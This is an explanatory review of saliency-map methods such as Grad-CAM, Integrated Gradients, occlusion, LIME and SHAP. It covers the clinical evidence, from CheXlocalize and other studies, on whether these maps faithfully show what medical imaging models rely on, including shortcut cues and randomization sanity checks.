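# Do saliency maps show what medical imaging models use? The clinical evidence and its lessons for overseeing AI

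## How saliency maps are made and what they could show

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image that shows which parts drove a model's prediction. On a chest radiograph, it usually appears as a patch of warm colour over the area that the method scores as important. It is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one decision rather than the model's general behaviour. Computer vision researchers built most of the methods between 2013 and 2017 for photographs of animals and everyday objects, and radiology researchers adopted them along with the networks they explain.

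Saliency maps appeal to medicine because a network that scores a radiograph for pneumonia returns a number without a reason. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, so that the doctor could learn the model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. That only works if the map shows what the model's output depends on, which is hard to check.

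### From a radiograph to a score

Most of the models in question are convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes these networks layer by layer. The input is a grid of pixel intensities. The first layer slides a set of small filters across it, and each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative values to zero (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU) and often shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers repeat this on the feature maps of earlier ones, so the patterns become more complex and the grids smaller. The last layers combine the final feature maps into one score per class.

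A network learns its filters during training. To build a COVID-19 model for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) started with a network that already classified ordinary photographs and gave it a new final layer with fifteen outputs, one for COVID-19 and fourteen for other chest findings. Training then compared each output with a label of 0 or 1 and slightly adjusted all the network's weights to reduce the error, over many passes through the images.

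These labels apply to the whole image and include no coordinates. The training error is the same whether a high score came from an opacity in the left lower lobe or from lettering in the corner of the film, so training gives the network no direct information about where the disease is. The network may well come to respond to the lesion anyway, because lesions predict labels, but other features of the image can predict them too.

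A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position rather than shape. Either rule fit the training images. On radiographs, the cue may be a laterality marker, the "L" or "R" that shows the side of the body, as DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 models.

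Accuracy on held-out images from the same source will not expose a shortcut, since those images contain it too. A saliency map might, and on photographs it sometimes has. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 image-search results for each. It did well on other search results but reached only 82% on a more balanced test set. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training images were men, while 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

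### Gradient methods

The oldest of the common methods asks how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score $S_c$ for class $c$ near the image $I_0$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel moves the score more than the same change to a dark one. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network and needs no boxes or outlines drawn by an expert.

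Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

*SmoothGrad* worked best with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and averaging the maps from more than 50 noisy copies of an image brought little further gain. It can be combined with other gradient methods, according to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might have accurately described the network. They judged the maps by eye because no ground truth existed, so they established only that averaging makes maps look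 better.

Gradients have a second weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image:

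$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values for all pixels sum to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. Because of the factor in front, a pixel as dark as the baseline gets a value of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which a map with a black baseline would never highlight. Air is dark on a radiograph, so a black baseline seems a poor choice for a collapsed lung, where the finding is partly a pocket of air.

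Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass by discarding negative gradients at each ReLU. Its maps are crisp, but Selvaraju and colleagues found, using a photograph of a cat and a dog, that they look nearly the same for different classes. When the researchers asked crowd workers which of two objects a map depicted, the workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone and 61% of the time when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

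### Grad-CAM, and a worked example

Grad-CAM is the method that recurs most often in the medical studies. It works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells and $y^c$ for the class score. Each feature map gets a weight, which is its average gradient, and the saliency map is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero:

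$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Take a network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells. The first has a 4 in the top-left cell, where the lesion is. The second has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, over a text marker. Let the weights be 0.5 and 1.5:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 1.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

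The map's value is 2 at the lesion and 3 at the marker, so it peaks at the marker even though the lesion produced the stronger activation.

Whether the map is right about this network depends on the gradients behind the averages. If the score is a linear function of these eight cells, and each feature map's gradient is the same in all four of its cells, then the lesion contributes 2 to the score and the marker 3, as the map shows. But if the second feature map's gradients are instead 0 in the marker's cell and 2 in the other three, with everything else unchanged, their average is still 1.5 and the map stays the same. The marker now contributes nothing, and the whole score comes from the lesion.

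*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. Averaging the gradients amounts to assuming that a feature matters equally everywhere in the image. This assumption holds exactly when the network averages each feature map into a single number straight after the layer in question, as the common ResNet design does after its last block. It can fail in other designs and at other layers. Even where it holds, the map describes cells of a late layer, and each cell can draw on pixels well outside its own square of the image.

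The maps are coarse because they have only one value for each cell in the network's last convolutional layer. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer is a 14×14 grid. Software then stretches the map to the size of the image by interpolation, which gives the familiar red blob its soft edges. On a chest radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm across, wider than many lung nodules. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target has to fill about four cells before the map's peak can land on it reliably, whatever the weights. A coarse map can also hide features that a finer one shows. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions such as the lower lungs, while finer gradient maps of the same images also picked out monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

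### Methods that hide parts of the image

A more direct approach is to cover part of an image and measure how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still in view. The part of an image that a network responds to internally may not be the part its output depends on. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded most to the lettering, but the class score was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

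Occlusion is slow because the model has to run again for each position of the square. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that a score may drop simply because the training data contained no images altered in this way. Still, occlusion is a natural standard for judging faster methods. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method. It was more faithful than its rivals, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

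*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides many parts of an image at once. It cuts the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random subsets of them, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The linear model's coefficients become the map. LIME treats the network as a black box, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the reason is the tone of the whole image rather than any patch. LIME would also fail to explain a model that relies on the overall exposure of a radiograph.

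SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the parts of the image as players who share out a payoff, the score, and credits each part with its average effect over every order in which the parts could join. In the classic form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, build on, part $i$ of the set $F$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

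Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive method of assigning credit to features meets three conditions: the credits sum to the model's output, absent features get no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when its contribution grows. LIME with its usual settings does not meet all three. Calculating the credits exactly requires a sum over every subset of the features, so in practice software estimates them from a sample of subsets. It also often assumes that the features are independent, but neighbouring patches of a chest image are not.

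Axioms also don't fully determine how to divide credit among a model's inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Both sets of attributions sum to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

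### Attention maps

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and, at each layer, compute attention weights that set how much each patch draws on every other. These weights already look like a map, so people display them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of a breast MRI classifier, describes the main variants. Last-layer attention shows how much the summary token, which the model uses to classify the image, draws on each patch in the final layer. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers to approximate how information travels through the network. It works in some tests but has no theoretical justification. Neither method is specific to a class, so a radiologist would get the same map for "benign" as for "malignant". Newer variants fix this by multiplying attention by the gradient of a class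 score.

### Localization, plausibility and faithfulness

When someone calls a saliency map good, they may mean any of three things.

Localization is how well the area a map highlights matches the position of a region an expert marked. Two common measures are the hit rate and intersection over union (IoU). The hit rate is the share of findings for which the map's highest-valued point falls inside the expert's region. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

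Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person who knows the subject. Faithfulness is how well it identifies what the model's output depends on. Poolpol and colleagues say a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping plausibility and faithfulness strictly separate. In their view, people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need one. Expert labels are no better, since they record what the model *should* have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That question is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied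 Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, whose results may differ between tasks and models.

Training can make a saliency map better at locating a tumour without clearly making it more faithful to what the model uses. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three kinds of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. The network was right 93.6% of the time, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour on only 27% of slices. They then added a training term that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. This raised the share of slices with the peak inside the tumour to 36%, but of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one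 got worse and one stayed the same.

### What an overseer can infer from a map

An overseer, meaning a person responsible for catching and correcting an AI system's errors, wants to know whether the model uses the lesion. The overseer has a saliency map, which either highlights the lesion or does not. This gives four cases, leaving aside models that use the lesion in part.

| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights something else |
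|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the lesion** | Faithful map of a good model | Unfaithful map of a good model (false alarm) |
| **Model does not use the lesion** | Unfaithful map of a bad model (false reassurance) | Faithful map of a bad model (fault exposed) |

The map tells the overseer the column. The question was about the row.

A variation on the 2×2 example shows that two networks can produce the same saliency map even when one relies mostly on the lesion and the other only on the marker. In the first network, the lesion's feature map has a gradient of 1.5 in every cell and the marker's has a gradient of 0.5. The saliency map has values of 6 at the lesion and 1 at the marker, which are their true contributions to the score. In the second network, the lesion's feature map has a gradient of 0 in the lesion's cell and 2 in the other three, while the marker's has a gradient of 2 in the marker's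 cell and 0 elsewhere. The averages are still 1.5 and 0.5, so the saliency map is the same, but the second network's score comes entirely from the marker.

The pituitary tumours in Akter and colleagues' study raise the same difficulty in the right-hand column. The network classified about 95% of them correctly, but the maps' hit rate was 7%. The network could plausibly have ignored the tumours, since earlier work had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image. It may instead have used the tumours and Grad-CAM missed them, or they may have been too small for Grad-CAM's grid. We cannot tell from the maps alone which explanation is correct.

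A saliency map is still useful evidence to the extent that good models produce reassuring maps more often than bad ones do. A single map can't show how large that difference is. Estimating it requires studies of the method, and different kinds of study inform different parts of the table.

Comparisons with radiologists' annotations measure how often maps fall in the left-hand column. They show whether a map could be used to locate disease, but not what the model used. Randomization tests replace the model's learned weights with random ones to check whether the map depends on what the model learned. A method that fails is useless for showing what the model used, and one that passes may still highlight the wrong place. Perturbation tests measure faithfulness more directly by hiding or restoring the highlighted regions, but they require feeding the model unnatural images.

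Experiments with planted shortcuts come closest to testing whether saliency maps reveal what a model uses. Experimenters add a cue to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and then check whether the maps reveal it. The result is limited to the kind of cue they planted. Searches for shortcuts in models trained on real hospital data can show that a map led someone to a genuine fault, but not how many faults the maps missed.

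Reader studies test whether clinicians make better decisions when they interpret cases with the maps than without them. Even a clear benefit would not show that the maps are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make fewer mistakes, but every map would still misrepresent what the model used.

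## Studies that compare saliency maps with radiologists' annotations

Researchers in radiology most often test a saliency map by asking an expert to mark the disease and then checking whether the map highlights the same place. They can run this test on any image model, and clinicians can easily understand the expert's marks. However, the test measures localization, and its scores are easy to misread.

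### How the scores work

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the map's hot region coincides with the radiologist's outline and 0 when the two do not overlap. Suppose the hot region covers 400 pixels, including all of a 100-pixel lesion. The two regions share 100 pixels and together cover 400, so the IoU is only 0.25 even though the hot region covers the whole lesion. The map counts as a hit only if its highest point is inside the lesion.

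The two scores can rank maps in opposite orders. If a smaller hot region of 100 pixels covers only half of the lesion, the shared area is 50 pixels and the combined area is 150, so the IoU rises to 0.33. But if the peak lies outside the lesion, this map misses, while the map with the larger hot region may have hit.

Both scores also depend on the size of the lesion. If a finding fills 40% of the image, a randomly placed peak would hit it 40% of the time, so a high hit rate on large findings means little. Coarse maps of small findings get a low IoU, as the 400-pixel example shows. A heatmap has a value at every pixel, so computing IoU also requires a cut-off to define the highlighted region, and researchers choose that cut-off in different ways.

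### CheXlocalize

The most detailed comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs with a label for each image but no outlines, and tested the saliency maps on 668 radiographs from 500 other patients.

Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, created the reference by outlining ten findings on the test images. Three other radiologists then independently outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. These three radiologists' scores against the reference are the human benchmark. Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) distributes the annotations as the CheXlocalize dataset.

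The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The first three build their maps from a late layer's feature maps. The last two pass the network's output score back through its layers and divide it among the pixels. Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three network designs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4) and the other four methods on DenseNet121 alone. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists in detail.

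The benchmark radiologists knew which findings each image contained. To keep the comparison fair, the team scored maps only on images that showed the finding, so the network's false positives did not count against its maps. The team also averaged the maps from an ensemble of networks. A single network's maps located all ten findings less accurately than the ensemble's by IoU, and six of the ten less accurately by hit rate.

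Even with the ensemble, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. It was significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower.

A network can be very good at detecting a finding even though the peak of its saliency map often falls elsewhere. For support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and breathing tubes, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, which means it would score a random image with a device above a random image without one about 97% of the time. Yet the peak of its map fell on a device in only 35.5% of cases.

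Small size and elongated shape explain much of the shortfall. Saporta and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each geometric feature of the findings. The predicted IoU was 0.566 higher for the largest example of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact. Some of this difference comes from how IoU is calculated, but hits were also rarer for small and elongated findings. The team suspects the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, whose cells are far wider than a catheter. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one large patch.

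Maps also agreed better with the reference when the network was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was 0.285, and Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model makes a confident positive prediction. Part of this correlation probably came from how they calculated it. For this analysis they blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a threshold, so a diseased image with a low score automatically got an IoU of zero. The hit rate was calculated without blanking, and it was linked with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

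### Radiologists as a yardstick

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the human benchmark on two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). Its IoU on consolidation was more than double the radiologists'. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding.

A blurry map can have a higher IoU than an expert's outline. If the reference radiologist outlines a hazy area of 100 square centimetres and a second radiologist outlines only the densest 30 square centimetres within it, the second radiologist's IoU is 0.30. A blob of 250 square centimetres that covers the whole area scores 0.40. Saporta and colleagues observed that the maps' regions tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines, but they did not establish that this is why the maps scored higher.

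*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reprints the benchmark radiologists' hit rates, which suggest that the radiologists disagreed about the two findings in different ways. For atelectasis, the point they chose fell inside the reference outline 87% of the time. They mostly agreed on where the collapse was, but not on how far it extended. For consolidation the figure was 51%, so about half the time one expert's best single point lay outside another expert's outline. Radiologists' annotations are therefore an inconsistent standard for judging saliency maps on consolidation.

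A network trained on outlines can also outperform radiologists at drawing them. *CheXseg* (Gadgil, Endo and colleagues, 2021) trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on a mixture of radiologists' outlines and Grad-CAM maps of CheXpert images. The best network exceeded the radiologists' IoU by 156% on atelectasis, 70% on airspace opacity and 30% on pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The network may have learned how the reference annotators draw atelectasis, since it seems unlikely that it located the condition so much better than trained readers. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists learn different conventions in different places, and the three benchmark readers in their study had all certified in Vietnam.

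Radiologists agree closely on the location of normal anatomy. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (2022), radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs agreed with an average IoU of about 0.92. In CheXlocalize, the highest agreement between radiologists on any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. The two figures are not strictly comparable because boxes are easier to match than outlines, but an IoU of 0.3 for a saliency map is a worse result for a heart than for a hazy opacity, on which radiologists themselves agree less.

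### CT, mammography and retinal scans

Agreement in studies of other kinds of scan ranges from excellent to very low. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports one of the most favourable results. Grad-CAM reached a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 against radiologists' outlines on 912 images. That IoU equals the highest between radiologists in CheXlocalize. The three radiologists who reviewed the maps judged that only three to five lesions were missing or too faint, mostly nodules under 3 mm or with low contrast. But a hit rate of 0.91 implies that the map's peak lay outside the lesion on about 80 images, so radiologists who review maps by eye seem to accept errors that the hit rate counts.

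*Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports an even higher figure, an IoU of 0.82 between experts' markings and class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. This figure is based on 20 radiographs. Radiologists agree poorly about consolidation, which is how pneumonia often appears on a radiograph, so the result needs to be confirmed on a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

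Even when a saliency map highlights a clear location, radiologists may disagree about what it shows. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung-cancer CT scans and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in the words they would use in a report. The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas and agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five. They agreed most on normal structures, mainly blood vessels.

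Three of the scans in that experiment showed benign disease that the AI had classified as malignant. Most of the radiologists labelled the highlighted areas in these scans as nodules. They also used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for benign scans that the AI had classified correctly, so the highlighting would have given them little reason to overrule the AI.

Gandomkar and colleagues cite a much better result for the retina. Kermany and colleagues made occlusion maps of optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, and experts confirmed that the maps highlighted the most clinically significant area in nearly 95% of images. Asking experts to confirm a map they have already seen is a looser test than comparing the map with an outline drawn beforehand.

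Results for mammography fall in between. *LENS* (2026) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer and has a built-in branch that scores patches of the image for signs of a lesion. On 193 mammograms with boxes drawn by radiologists, it reports a hit rate of 73.1% and an IoU of 0.245 for the eight highest-scoring patches. The hit rate was 87.5% for suspicious calcifications (bright specks) but 42.9% for architectural distortion (a subtle change in the tissue pattern), which appeared in only 14 images. In brain MRI, by contrast, the plain Grad-CAM maps of Akter and colleagues usually missed the tumour.

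### Transformers and multimodal models

The question remains open for newer network designs. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on four tasks involving colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone abnormalities. Medical experts drew a box around the disease in 50 images for each task. The team then compared Grad-CAM with last-layer attention and the Chefer method, which passes gradients and relevance scores back through all the layers.

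Attention maps generally had the best hit rates and the Chefer method the best IoU, while Grad-CAM usually ranked last. On breast MRI, the attention maps hit the tumour in 18 to 52% of images, depending on the model's initialization, and Grad-CAM in at most 12%. No method's mean IoU on breast MRI exceeded 0.08, partly because of how Chung and colleagues scored the maps. They drew the tightest box around the hottest 5% of pixels, so the box always covered at least 5% of the image. If the tumour box fills 1% of the image, the IoU therefore cannot exceed 0.2. A few stray hot pixels can also stretch the map's box across the whole breast.

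Chung and colleagues' results also show that overlap with annotations is only loosely related to a model's accuracy. On the oesophagus images, the model that started from random weights was 69% accurate, against about 85% for the three pretrained models, but its attention maps had the highest hit rate, 98%. Chung and colleagues attribute this to large annotation boxes, which inflate the hit rate for any method. On polyps, the model that started from random weights was 96.0% accurate and had a hit rate of 96%, while a model pretrained on labelled photographs was 99.7% accurate and had a hit rate of 36%.

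*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. On breast ultrasound and images of blood cells, Grad-CAM gave the most faithful and best-localized maps when researchers applied it to DINO, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images before its medical training. The study compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers and which Chung and colleagues did not test. The ranking of methods on one architecture and one kind of image apparently does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

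Users can also ask general-purpose models where a finding is. *Beyond Diagnosis* reports a test of this on nine of the CheXlocalize findings, with a grid laid over each radiograph so that the model could answer in coordinates. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, was right 49.7% of the time, and MedGemma, a specialized medical model, 17.7%. A conventional network built for the task reached 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%. The test measures whether a model can find the disease when asked, but accurate coordinates don't establish what drove the model's diagnosis, and neither does an accurate heatmap.

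### What a miss can mean

Saporta and colleagues point out that there are three possible explanations when a map misses the lesion. The network may rely on something other than the disease, and the map correctly shows this. The network may use the disease, but the map is wrong. Or both the network and the map may be at fault. The second possibility worries them most because it could lead people to reject a sound model. They conclude that overlap scores cannot distinguish these cases.

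A model whose map is exact by design matches radiologists' annotations somewhat better. Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet cuts a radiograph into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately and averages the 64 scores, which the map displays. No information passes between squares, so anything that contributes to the result must show up in its own square. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the model classified images about as well as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908. The table gives the hit rates for both models and the human benchmark.

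| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM, ordinary network | Patch scores, MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.395 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.389 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
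| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| **Mean** | **0.814** | **0.376** | **0.485** |

For support devices, the patch scores peaked on a device in 67% of cases and Grad-CAM did in 27%. If the ordinary network uses similar evidence to the patch model, it probably used many of the tubes and wires that Grad-CAM missed. But the evidence may differ, because the ordinary network can use context from across the image and the patch model cannot. The gap for pneumothorax is larger, but it is based on very few images, and the confidence interval for the patch scores runs from 0.5 to 1.

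For the enlarged heart, by contrast, the patch scores peaked inside the radiologists' outline only 27% of the time. An unfaithful map doesn't explain this, at least at the scale of whole patches, because the strongest evidence usually did lie outside the outline. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on something irrelevant. Wienholt and colleagues observe that radiologists naturally outline the whole heart, while a network may need only the edges that show how wide it is. If a patch straddles the edge, the peak could easily fall just outside the outline.

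Grad-CAM's average varies considerably with the network. It was 0.376 here, while Saporta and colleagues' figures imply about 0.57 for their ensemble on the same test set. The ranking of methods also depends on which images are included. Grad-CAM++ had the best mean IoU, 0.238, on correctly detected findings alone. When Wienholt and colleagues also counted false alarms and missed findings, a version of the patch map scored 0.069, higher than Grad-CAM++ at 0.054.

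Good overlap is no more conclusive than poor overlap. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every radiograph with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every other one carries "L", and a network that uses only the letter. A saliency method that highlights bones at random will sometimes land on a fracture, so it gets a better hit rate than a method that correctly highlights the letter, although it reveals nothing about the network. Something similar could happen with real findings that always appear in the same part of the chest. For example, a map that was identical for every patient, with its peak over the heart, would score well on enlarged hearts.

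Conversely, a useful map can score zero, as one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples shows. The models wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax in a radiograph, and all four saliency methods highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to drain the air around the lung, so a tube predicts the label. The maps exposed this shortcut, but an overlap score that includes false alarms gives them zero. There is a strong argument for testing more than overlap, and Arun and colleagues made localization only one of their four tests of saliency maps.

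### Maps as pointers

A saliency map may still serve to show radiologists where to look, which doesn't require explaining why the network gave its score. For that purpose, overlap is the right thing to measure, and a map that finds the lesion is useful even if the network based its score on the marker. Wienholt and colleagues also distinguish outlining a disease from explaining a decision. According to Saporta and colleagues, many large vendors of chest X-ray software already display the location of suspected findings.

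The lung CT study gives this reply some support. The three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the Grad-CAM maps to 99.9% with them, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they read every scan first without the map and then with it, so part of the gain may have come from a second look.

A developer who only wants to know where disease is can also train a network to locate it directly. Gadgil and colleagues compared ways of doing this on the ten CheXpert findings. A segmentation network trained only on processed saliency maps reached a mean IoU of 0.156. One trained on radiologists' outlines of 150 images reached 0.246, and one trained on both reached 0.270. The maps evidently contain some information about location, since adding them helped, but a fairly small set of expert outlines produced better results than the maps did.

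Saliency maps also tend to point to the wrong place when a radiologist would most want their help. In *LENS*, the hit rate was 86.5% when the model's prediction was correct and 36.5% when it was wrong, so the map was most likely to mislead a radiologist on the images where the model had already erred. Few radiologists need help to find an enlarged heart, but a small nodule is easy to overlook, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists in CheXlocalize on lung lesions.

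## Tests of whether the maps depend on the model

A saliency map can highlight a lesion without containing any information about the network. An edge detector, software that marks sharp changes in brightness, traces the ribs, the heart and many lesions on a radiograph without a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with an edge detector's output for the same photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. They proposed destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes, a test that needs no expert annotations.

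### The randomization test

The test starts with a trained network, an image and the saliency map for that image. The experimenter replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and computes the map again, then repeats this one layer at a time, moving down the network, until no learned weights remain. At each step, the experimenter measures how similar the new map is to the original. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no structure in common. If the map still looks the same once all the weights are random, it must come from the image and the network's architecture, not from what the network learned.

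Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on a large photograph classifier, which they randomized in 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized.

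Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs, but stayed high when they used absolute values. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. A heatmap that displays only magnitudes therefore looks convincing whether or not the network is trained.

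A variant of the test shuffles the training labels instead of the weights. The researchers trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, which is possible only by memorizing them. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. Plain gradient maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map does not change when the network is trained on these diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

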